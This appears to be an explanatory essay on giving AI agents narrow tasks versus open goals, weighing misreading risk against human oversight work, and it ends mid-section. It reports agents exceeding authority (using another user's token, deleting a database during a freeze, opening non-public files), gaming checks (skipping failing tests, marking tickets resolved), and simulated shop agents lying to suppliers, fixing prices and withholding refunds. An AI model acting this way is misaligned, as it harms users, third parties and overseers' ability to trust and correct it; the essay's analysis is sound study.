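# Narrow Tasks or Open Goals for AI: The Risk of Misreading and the Cost in Human Work

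## Narrow tasks and open goals

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. The person who gives it work is its user (the "principal", in economics). The user can assign a bounded task, which is limited in scope, time and effort and has an end point, or an open goal, which specifies a result to bring about in the world and leaves the means and intermediate steps to the agent. An open goal saves human work but leaves more room for misreading, which occurs when the agent acts on an interpretation of the instruction that the user didn't intend.

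People now make this choice routinely, especially in programming. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent. The share of interactions in which users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. The paper also points out that delegating a task always means delegating some freedom over how to do it, because an ordinary request, such as "fix a piece of code", leaves out most of the method. Bounded tasks and open goals therefore differ in degree, and many real assignments fall between them.

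### One shop, two assignments

The owner of a small online shop could ask an agent to rewrite the descriptions of her 40 products, or to raise the shop's profit next quarter. These assignments may overlap, since better descriptions are one way to sell more, but they differ in who picks the subgoals, how long the work runs, which effects the owner authorises, and when the work counts as done.

If the owner asks for new descriptions, she has picked the subgoal herself. She has decided, rightly or wrongly, that the text is holding back sales, and the agent decides only the wording. If she asks for profit, the agent has to work out what is holding the business back. It might raise prices, drop slow-selling lines, find a cheaper supplier, buy advertising or tighten the returns policy, and each of these involves further choices.

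The rewriting takes hours at most, and little about the shop changes in that time. The profit goal runs for three months, during which suppliers change their terms, competitors cut prices, and the owner may change her mind about what she wants.

When the owner asks for descriptions, she authorises changes to 40 pieces of text. When she asks for profit, she clearly authorises some spending and some price changes, but not fake reviews or a loan in her name. Her one sentence gives no guidance on the many actions between these, such as dropping a product that sells badly but that she is proud of.

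The descriptions are done when all forty are acceptable. Raising profit has no such endpoint, because a higher figure is always better. The end of the quarter sets a deadline, but that alone does not make the goal a bounded task, since the agent could always do more before then. "Raise profit by 5%, then stop" comes closer, because the agent can reach the target and finish, although it can still choose how to get there.

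The scope of an assignment is the set of actions and effects that the user's instruction, read in context, authorises. The agent's discretion is the set of choices it may make without consulting anyone. An action can be within the scope but outside the agent's discretion, as when the owner allows price changes but insists on seeing each one first.

Software cannot look up the scope of a plain-language request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a user who writes "triage these tickets" expresses a goal but does not supply a machine-checkable record of the permitted operations, objects, recipients and time window. The model infers a chain of operations, which leaves a gap between what the user intended and what the system can enforce.

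*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers a formal account of such a boundary, which it calls a delegation envelope. An action lies inside the envelope if it meets four kinds of condition: semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional. Inside, the agent may act; at the boundary it must ask; outside, it must escalate the matter or abstain. Since an agent often has to infer from natural language whether an action meets the conditions, the paper adds a probabilistic version, in which the envelope contains an action *a* if

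Pr(*a* meets all four conditions, given the history and the agreed terms) ≥ α(R(*a*)).

Here R(*a*) is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. In the shop, a 90% probability that a step is permissible might be enough for a new headline but far too low for cancelling a supplier's contract.

Developers have begun to write similar requirements into their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a published description of how its models should behave, requires the user and the assistant to share a clear "scope of autonomy". This scope specifies which subgoals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the assistant must pause. It also includes a timer, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything the assistant proposes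 a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit. The shop owner could narrow her profit goal in a similar way, for example by limiting the agent to advertising with a fixed budget, but someone would have to spend time settling those terms.

### The two costs

The owner faces both loss from misreading and oversight work. Loss from misreading is the damage done when the agent acts on the wrong interpretation. Oversight work is the time people spend specifying the task, answering the agent's questions, approving its actions, checking its results and repairing its mistakes.

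Reducing the risk of misreading tends to increase human work, and vice versa, because somebody has to make each choice involved. If the agent makes a choice, it may misread what the owner meant. To remove that risk, the owner must make the choice herself, answer a question about it or check the result. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide from a 2014 online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a machine's goal-directedness and human oversight as broad substitutes, because the more a person directs a machine, the less it needs to direct itself.

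The shop example shows the trade-off between human work and the risk of misreading. Before the owner could ask for new descriptions, she had to work out that the descriptions were the problem. Afterwards she has to read all 40, which takes two hours at three minutes each. In return, the worst likely result of a misreading is 40 poor texts, which she can replace with the old ones if she has kept them. The profit goal takes her one sentence to state, but a misreading of it could affect her customers, suppliers and bank account before she notices.

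The trade-off between the risk of misreading and the amount of human work usually holds, but not always. An agent that interprets instructions better can reduce both, and *Superintelligence 15* predicts that better alignment with human goals will make oversight less necessary. A poor agent can increase both. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a post by a user who supervised most of an agent's actions and found that this took several times longer than doing the work alone.

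An open goal does not always save as much oversight work as it first appears to. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) concludes that tasks whose outcomes are hard to verify, such as open-ended research, need either a highly trusted delegate or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. An owner can find the faults in a product description by reading it, but a good quarterly profit may hide a cut in customer service whose effects appear only in the following year. If she wants to know how the agent reached the figure, she has to reconstruct three months of decisions, which offsets some of the work she saved at the start.

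### Genies, sovereigns and the employee who needs no supervision

The distinction entered the discussion of advanced AI through Bostrom's book. He used "genie" for a system that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, and "sovereign" for a system that acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. He was writing about machines far more capable than people, but *Superintelligence 15* notes that "sovereign" also covers mundane cases, such as an AI that does an office job on its own authority. On that reading, an agent left to run the shop for profit is a small-scale sovereign.

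Bostrom considered the line between genies and sovereigns a fine one, since each could more or less emulate the other. He treated them as different approaches to control rather than as machines with different ultimate abilities. The shop example also suggests that waiting for orders offers little protection if the orders are broad, because a genie told to "raise my profit" has nearly all the latitude of a sovereign while it carries out that command.

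Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article on a website about AI alignment, closes this gap by restricting the orders as well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broad abilities across many fields. A task-based AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Its preference for the finished state must not keep growing as it expends more effort, a condition the profit goal fails. The article argues that such a system might be easier to make safe than a sovereign, though still extremely hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher, favours the approach but advises people to think through the problems of sovereigns first, because those who begin with tasks may overlook some of those problems.

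AI systems can also differ in what they learn about the user, regardless of the size of the task. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two extremes. An ambitious learner learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could go on pursuing those goals after the person's death, and over months and years it might choose quite different subgoals from the person's own. A narrow learner learns the subgoals that the person is actually pursuing, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without introducing new ones. It may depart from these only to correct mistakes that the person would recognise as mistakes.

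In the shop example, a narrow learner would infer that the owner wants accurate descriptions in her usual tone and does not want to annoy regular customers. An ambitious learner might conclude that she really wants more time with her family, and begin to wind the business down.

Christiano considers the ambitious approach very hard because it requires answers where people are uncertain and inconsistent, and where there may be no single fact about what a person wants. The objection to the narrow approach is that it appears to give up the much better long-term plans that a sufficiently clever machine could make. He replies that the narrow approach can probably achieve more than it seems to. People have clear intermediate goals, such as keeping control of their AI systems or understanding their own wishes better, and a machine could use all its abilities to pursue those. Narrow assistants could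 also help people make and carry out sophisticated plans of their own. He presents this as a reason for optimism, but concedes that researchers do not yet understand the connection well.

Arbital's *The steering problem* describes what users would ideally want. It asks whether someone with access to human-level cognitive abilities could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. Such a person can work without oversight, produce results that nobody needs to double-check, and pursue goals that nobody has precisely defined. The article calls this imaginary human Hugh. By its definition, a program is as useful as Hugh for some purpose if one can efficiently convert any project that relies on Hugh into one that relies on the program. The converted project must not take much longer, use many more resources, involve much more human labour or have significant additional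 side effects.

That definition covers both of the shop owner's problems. An agent falls short of Hugh if it pesters her all day, because of the labour that demands, or if it quietly offends her customers, because that is a side effect.

The article's example is an AI that runs an academic conference. The organisers could try to specify what makes a conference good, which seems time-consuming or impossible. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it would never do better than they do. Or they could tell it to maximise the participants' satisfaction. Evaluating that thoroughly would add greatly to the cost, and if the evaluation were superficial, the AI would design the conference to score well on it.

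Arbital's article accepts keeping a person in charge of every decision while AI systems remain relatively limited, but gives reasons why this fails at scale. A million people cannot affordably oversee a billion human-level machines. Human engineers cannot review individual web searches without intolerable delay, and a physics undergraduate cannot follow the reasoning of a team of world-class physicists. The article adds that without coordination, operations that drop oversight will probably outcompete those that keep it. The shop owner has only one agent, but she could not keep up with it if it adjusted prices every few minutes.

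### Supervised delegation

In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Tallinn and Ngo (2022) propose the AI delegate as a middle position between a tool and a fully autonomous AI. A tool offers a fixed set of functions through an interface, while a fully autonomous AI pursues its own goals over arbitrary lengths of time. A delegate can infer what people want and make decisions without consulting them at each step, but it does so only on request and has no lasting goals outside the work that someone has explicitly given it.

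A delegate in this sense tries to do only what its user intends, within the tasks the user has delegated. The user's words set the scope of those tasks, but the delegate interprets them as a person would, taking account of context and unstated assumptions. If the owner asked it to rewrite 40 descriptions, it would understand that it must keep the measurements correct and leave the safety warnings in, even though the owner mentioned neither.

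Tallinn and Ngo also adopt what they call the principle of deference, under which designers should be wary of AI systems that take actions their users have explicitly forbidden. If the owner has ruled out price changes, the delegate leaves prices alone, however strong its evidence that raising them would benefit her. Tallinn and Ngo worry that an AI which serves a person's ideal preferences or true interests might judge that it understands these better than the person does, and then hide information or disobey. Under the principle, a delegate may still refuse an order, for example when the order is illegal or unethical.

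The paper concedes that a delegate will not take an action outside the request, even one that would benefit the user, and will not actively stop the user from making a series of bad choices. It regards both limits as advantages because they draw a line short of full autonomy and guard against gradually crossing it before anyone understands the risks. It also acknowledges that autonomous systems would be faster because they need not wait for human decisions.

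How much the owner loses depends on whether the delegate may tell her what it notices. Suppose that, while rewriting descriptions, it finds signs that her main supplier is about to fail. It is not allowed to switch suppliers. The *Model Spec* is equally strict about acting outside the agreed scope, but it says the assistant should notify the user and seek approval where a broader scope would substantially improve the results. A message to the owner takes a few minutes of her attention and recovers most of the benefit, though she still loses whatever cannot wait for her reply.

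A harder problem is judging the scope of a task. Tallinn and Ngo want clear boundaries because these make it easier to train an AI to respect them, but they let context determine where the boundaries are. An agent can misjudge what its user permits, just as it can misjudge what she wants. The proposal makes such mistakes less harmful, because an agent that stays close to the request has less to be wrong about, but it does not eliminate them. Tallinn and Ngo therefore ask users to keep evaluating their delegates' behaviour and to mark down actions that went beyond the task, even welcome ones.

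### Misunderstanding and disregard

An agent can depart from its user's wishes because it misunderstands what the user meant, or because it understands and does something else. The *Model Spec* gives an example of misunderstanding in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Asking what the user meant would have prevented the loss. Asking doesn't help when an agent disregards the user's wishes, because the agent already understands them.

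Tallinn and Ngo use Christiano's definition of alignment, in which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what the person wants, whether or not it is right about what that is. The assistant that deleted the files may have been aligned in this sense but mistaken about what the person wanted.

Their chapter also explains how disregard could arise from ordinary training. Suppose developers train an AI to follow instructions in a virtual environment full of traps that would disable it. Avoiding the traps helps it follow the instructions, so the training rewards avoidance. An AI that avoids traps only to finish its work earns nearly the same reward as one that has come to value survival for its own sake, so developers cannot be sure which they have produced. The difference would show only when an instruction conflicted with survival. The chapter suggests adding such conflicts to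 the training, for example by rewarding the AI for walking into a trap when told to, but says developers will probably have trouble anticipating all the unwanted incentives.

User reports contain many cases that look like disregard. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and extracted 6,623 accounts of agents that departed from what their users expected. Violations of explicit instructions made up 13.0% of these accounts, and departures from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved, made up 11.5%. Actions outside the intended scope accounted for 7.5%, and needless requests for permission or input for only 1.2%. These are shares of complaints and do not measure how often each failure happens. In their survey of 73 experienced users, the ranking of failures by experience was unrelated to the ranking on Reddit.

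The accounts also describe only what users saw agents do, which seldom establishes why the agents did it. An agent that ignores an instruction may have lost track of it in a long session or misjudged when it applied. Other cases leave less doubt, such as one in which a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass and the agent marked them to be skipped. Skipping the tests hardly seems a plausible reading of the request.

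Narrowing a task helps against both misunderstanding and disregard. A narrower request leaves the agent fewer things to interpret. Its wording does little against disregard, because an agent that sets aside one instruction may also set aside the instruction to stay within bounds, but a limit that holds without the agent's cooperation does help. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* contrasts scoped delegation, which restricts the resources, operations and time available for a task, with unscoped delegation, which grants general authority that an agent can reuse across tasks. If the shop's software lets the agent edit only 40 text fields, the owner's prices are safe from both problems, provided the restriction holds. The profit goal does not allow so tight a limit, because an agent that can change prices, place orders and write to customers in the owner's interest can also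 do all of these against it.

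## How an open goal is misread

When the shop owner tells her agent to raise profit next quarter, the agent can go badly wrong without breaking any rule she has stated. Usually, she names the goal but leaves most of her constraints unsaid, so the agent fills the gaps with assumptions and chooses subgoals. It then keeps trying to raise profit even after higher profit no longer reflects what she wants.

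### From one sentence to a plan

The owner has ordinary reasons for leaving things unsaid. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares the goals people give to AI systems with contracts. Economists have long treated contracts as incomplete, because people make drafting mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every case takes effort. The owner cannot forbid fake reviews until she has thought of them. She would also have to write down things she has never needed to explain to a human employee, such as that the shop pays its suppliers.

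The agent therefore has to supply the missing limits itself. In a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked for a pull request (a proposal to merge new code into a project) on the code-hosting site GitHub, but did not provide the necessary credentials. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article on the model's release, the model found another user's access token and used it without permission. Anthropic called this kind of behaviour "overly agentic"; a human colleague would normally have asked for the missing credentials.

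Choosing subgoals adds another source of error, because an agent can come to treat a step towards the goal as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this with a small mathematical example in which an agent maximises its average reward over time. Reaching the real goal gives a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average. If the proxy, the measure that stands in for what the person wants, also gives a small reward for staying at an intermediate step, the agent gets a higher average by staying there forever.

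Similarly, a shop agent that counted each newsletter sign-up as a small success could spend the quarter collecting sign-ups, because they arrive every day and the sales they might lead to take months. The paper's mathematical example is an extreme case, constructed to show how much damage a slight error in the proxy can do, and many slight errors do little harm.

### Pushing the target too far

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain mathematically the last step, in which the agent pursues the target for too long. For a version with two quantities, suppose the shop has ten hours of staff time a day to divide between selling, *x*, and looking after existing customers, *y*, so *x* + *y* = 10. The owner cares about both, with diminishing returns, and her true value is log *x* + log *y*, using natural logarithms. She mentions only sales, so the agent maximises log *x*.

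| Hours on selling (*x*) | Hours on existing customers (*y*) | Proxy: log *x* | True value: log *x* + log *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | 2.30 | −6.91 |

If the shop starts with one hour of selling, the agent helps at first. The proxy and the owner's true value both rise until the hours are equal, and if she checked during that stretch, she would conclude that she had chosen a good target. After that, the proxy keeps rising while her true value falls, and at nine hours her true value is back where it started. Between 9 and 9.99 hours, the proxy gains only 0.10 and her true value drops by 4.50, because existing customers end up with 36 seconds of attention a day. Her true value has no lower limit as *y* approaches zero.

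In the general model, the state of the world consists of *L* attributes, and the person's utility *U* is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint, *C* ≤ 0, represents limited resources. *C* also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's only link to the person's utility is a proxy she gives it, which covers *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The agent then changes the world step by step, raising the proxy to its highest feasible value or, if there is none, without limit.

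Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising a proxy that leaves out some of the attributes a person cares about will eventually bring her utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is set. This holds for any continuous proxy that increases in the attributes it covers. The first condition is that, for every *u*, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least *u* to her is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or bad for her. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor.

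The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among all feasible states worth at least *u* to the person. From there, the agent can still raise the proxy by taking a little from an attribute that the proxy omits and adding a little to one that it covers. The proxy's maximum must therefore lie among states worth less than *u*. A better search method does not help, because the maximum is in the same place however the agent searches for it.

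The theorem's condition is both necessary and sufficient, so the guarantee fails without it. If the set of good feasible states is not compact for some *u*, an agent can maximize at least one incomplete proxy while the person's utility keeps returning to *u* or better.

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to interpret. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources that the increase uses up:

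(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ).

The set is compact if each sensitivity never increases and shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, if *U* and *C* are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and if the resource cost of each attribute never falls below some positive amount. In the staffing example, the sensitivity of selling is 1/*x*. The tenth hour of selling is worth much less to the owner than the first, but the agent keeps adding more.

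The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. In the simulation, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, so choosing a better pair only delays the decline.

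### Where real cases differ from the model

The theorem applies to an agent that never stops, and it does not specify when the decline begins. A shop agent of moderate ability that works for three months may benefit its owner the whole time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the result among arguments for limiting how hard an AI system optimises, and stopping the system early is one way to do that.

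Attributes can also support each other. Satisfied customers come back, so an agent that pursues profit has a reason to treat them well even if the owner doesn't mention them. That reason weakens as the deadline for measuring profit approaches. If the owner measures profit at the end of the quarter, customers who leave in the following quarter don't reduce the measured profit.

Real floors may also be higher than the theorem requires. Shops must give certain refunds under consumer law, and software can block some actions. If the owner in the staffing example reserved one hour a day for existing customers, the agent would stop at nine hours of selling, and the owner's value would be 2.20. She would be worse off than with an even split, but her loss would be limited.

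The basic model keeps the proxy fixed, but in practice people revise their instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend the model to let the person replace the proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals. This does not help against the worst possible agent, which might destroy much of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The only safe policy is to switch that agent off immediately, which leaves the person no better off than before.

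The person can do better if the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only when this frees resources for a mentioned one. She should then put the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity into the proxy. With the right proxy of this kind, every gain near the starting point is a real gain for her, and she changes the proxy before the agent moves too far. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with her reaction time and she keeps the ability to intervene.

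Another extension requires the agent to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, so that any rise in the proxy is a rise in utility. This restriction is mainly useful to an owner who cannot list all those attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to implement, because the list is presumably long and nobody knows all of it.

For today's agents, the most important assumption is that only the proxy connects the agent to the person's wishes. A language model has learned a great deal from its training text about what shop owners want and what customers resent, but tests are needed to show whether it acts on that knowledge when its instruction mentions only money.

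### Agents in charge of a business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI systems, has run such tests in real premises and in simulation. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the two companies put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small automated store in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic describes the store as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. They told the model to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would be bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

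The agent lost money at first. It also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let the staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). A later kiosk in a newspaper's offices began with $1,000. Futurism reports that the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish before going broke. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

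In 2026 Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, at $7,500 a month, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna's only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna chose the stock and decor and hired two people. It did not tell them up front in their interviews that an AI would be their only boss, and it failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Andon Labs, which formally employs both workers and guarantees their pay, had not expected the shop to make much money. By September visitors found that it had too few customers and was losing money fast.

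An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, had a similar assignment at a café in Stockholm. Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that after roughly a month the café had made $5,700 in sales and used more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona had obtained electricity, permits for outdoor seating and accounts with bakeries. It had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona had lost its record of earlier orders because they had dropped out of the text the model could still process.

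In most of these failures, the agents evidently understood that the goal was profit and tried to make one, but did it badly because they lost track of their own actions or gave way to whoever was talking to them. In the job interviews, by contrast, Luna's instruction did not mention candour with applicants, and the agent did not adopt that norm on its own.

AI agents can now make money in simulation, but the way they do it is a problem. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to earn as much as it can. *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that some of the suppliers are adversarial, so they may cheat as well as the model. In an earlier round, the model was told to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance after one year.

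Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from late September, each averaged over six runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ended the year with $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. All three models deceived suppliers, though they did not collude on prices. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

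GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance on the public leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, at $15,515. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times as much. The agents are far from the limit at which the theorem predicts disaster, but they already treat suppliers in ways that few real owners would accept.

Earlier rounds also involved collusion between competing models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with other agents and invented rival bids when it negotiated with suppliers. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. The models could write to a simulated management, but every message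 received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion against two competitors. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

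The models' written reasoning suggests that they recognised the norms they were breaking, which looks more like disregard than misreading. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor and passing it off as market stabilisation. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, and afterwards moved towards similar coordination. However, this limit came from the law, and Andon Labs had not given it to the models. An instruction to do whatever it takes could also be read as permitting lies to a supplier, in which case a model that lied was following it.

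These results may not carry over to real businesses. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation, and a model that believes this may behave better when real people could be hurt. But Andon Labs found that Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in the same kind of simulation, even when they tried to induce it to. They speculate that the model's refusals depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than on how much harm it would do.

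Misconduct does not seem to be necessary for a good result. GPT-5.6 Sol paid its customers far more than Opus 5 did and still won their competitive games. Fable 5 lied and colluded but finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The evidence is mixed, since Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model but also a drop in its earnings.

Stating a limit can help. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests AI systems that manage other AI systems. A clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested, so at least some of what looks like disregard may come from what the instruction leaves out. An owner who wrote "raise profit, and deal honestly with suppliers and customers" would need only a few more seconds and could reasonably expect better conduct, though it would not be guaranteed.

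### Complaints from ordinary use

Business tests show what a few models do with one sort of goal. The Reddit study by Mittal and colleagues covers a wider range of assignments. They collected posts from eight communities, many of them about coding, published between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts from each community until they had found 15 failures, then drafted categories from those 120 posts. They then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure the draft had missed. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups.

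The researchers left out cases in which an agent could not solve a programming problem. A language model classified the whole collection and found failures in 4,367 posts. Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 95 posts to check the model's labels. The model's labels were correct about 95% of the time, but it missed around a third of the failures the researchers found.

| Group | Typical failure | Share of reported failures |
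|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | Works on without progress, or uses far more time or money than the job deserves | 29.0% |
| Adherence failure | Ignores an instruction or abandons an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Claims to have done work that it has not done | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary failure | Goes outside the task, or takes a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
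| Social norm violation | Sounds too certain, flatters or gives in too easily | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Reveals data to people or tools that should not have it | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Achieves the measured result without the intended one | 1.9% |

The smallest group fits the theorem most closely. One user's company measured a customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Speed was a proxy that left out another attribute, whether the problems were solved.

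The low figure of 1.9% may partly reflect how hard such failures are to see, since users will not post about failures they never discover. In the survey, 14 to 17 experienced users rated each category. Only 4 of 17 had encountered deceptive optimisation, while 15 of 17 had encountered an agent that deferred to them against the evidence, a failure visible in the agent's reply. Across all 23 categories, participants expected the failures they considered more severe to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Failures rated both severe and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without permission and reporting work that the agent had not done.

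The most common category, at 15.4% of reports, was agents that kept running after they had stopped making progress. This problem has more to do with missing end points than with misunderstood wishes. In one account, the agent apologised 64 times and tried 294 times to stop itself. With an open goal, neither the agent nor the user can easily tell useful persistence from waste.

The researchers also found 276 reports of agents that took serious or hard-to-reverse steps without checking with the user, compared with 81 of agents that asked when they should have carried on. However, a user who loses a week's work is more likely to complain than one who has to answer an extra question.

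### Limits that agents crossed

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted the live database of an app he was building. It did so during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent may have lost track of the freeze or failed to connect it with the command it was running. But the instruction left little to interpret, so the case is closer to disregard than to misreading.

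In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was looking for statistics opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. This incident is harder to classify because the outcome alone does not show whether the agent knew the files were off limits. A request for statistics leaves the agent to decide where to look, so it may have opened the files without establishing that they were private. In that case, it misjudged the scope of the request. If it recognised that the files were off limits and opened them anyway, it disregarded a limit that most people would consider obvious.

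In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Here too, the test results don't show whether the model couldn't tell where its scope ended or could tell and carried on. According to TechRepublic, the AI company Hugging Face attributed a July 2026 breach of its systems to an autonomous AI system. That breach is harder to explain as a misreading, because no ordinary assignment authorises an attack on another business.

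### The literal genie

Writers on AI safety used to worry about a genie that, unlike Bostrom's, grants the exact words of a wish and ignores what the person meant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell begin with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved when his food did too. Capable language models seem unlikely to take a request so literally. They have learned what people usually mean from vast amounts of human writing, and they apply much of that knowledge to an ordinary request such as raising a shop's profit.

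Developers now train for this directly. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article in the Italian trade press, reports that the model uses context to fill routine gaps, asks targeted questions when the answer could change the result, and waits for input before important decisions. The article concludes that the model no longer carries out instructions literally and has begun to work like a collaborator.

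Some of the evidence supports this view. Luna and Mona worked out from only a few sentences that a business needs staff, suppliers and equipment. In the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, the share of adherence failures, such as ignored instructions, fell from 31.43% to 20.65% over 18 months. Some of that fall may reflect growth in other complaints, since complaints about endless or wasteful work did grow. The researchers suggest one possible explanation: models have become better at following instructions, and users have responded by delegating larger and more complex tasks. If so, better understanding reduces the risk of misreading any given assignment, but people offset some of that improvement by delegating assignments with more to misread.

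An agent may also fail to act on what it understands. Unlike a literal genie, Fable 5 could explain that price-fixing was illegal, but it fixed prices anyway. The cause may lie in training. If training rewards a model for a high balance, a better grasp of the owner's other wishes may not change how it acts. The theorem then still applies, because it depends on what the agent optimises, not on what it knows. If the model instead treats "profit" as shorthand for everything the owner would want from a well-run shop, the theorem does not apply, because the proxy no longer drives its choices. The tests suggest that current models fall somewhere between these two cases, and that a model can move from one to the other within a single run.

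A third problem is that some of the owner's wishes appear nowhere in her instruction or records, such as her wish to keep a product she is proud of even though it sells badly. Even an agent that understood every instruction and respected every limit it knew of would have to ask her about such wishes or guess from what other owners want, and most other owners would drop the product.

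## What bounded tasks prevent and whether large projects fit them

An agent that rewrites 40 product descriptions does not need to know which slow-selling product the owner is proud of. Most of her unstated wishes don't affect a task that small. Yudkowsky thinks the same kind of restriction would make a task-based AI easier to handle than a sovereign, even if both were far more capable than today's systems.

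Arbital's article on task-directed AGI gives four reasons to prefer a task-based system. Such a system can consult its user, its developers can limit its powers, its work comes to an end, and a user can describe how to do one task safely more easily than they can describe everything people value. Each reason depends on a condition that may not hold.

### Questions, powers, end points and descriptions

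A task-based AI can ask its user questions before and during the work. Yudkowsky adds that this helps only if the system recognises when a situation is ambiguous. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell a well-known parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and that the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. Since brightness gave the right answer for every training picture, nothing in those pictures indicated that a second reading existed. The ability to ask questions therefore doesn't prevent mistakes that a system makes confidently.

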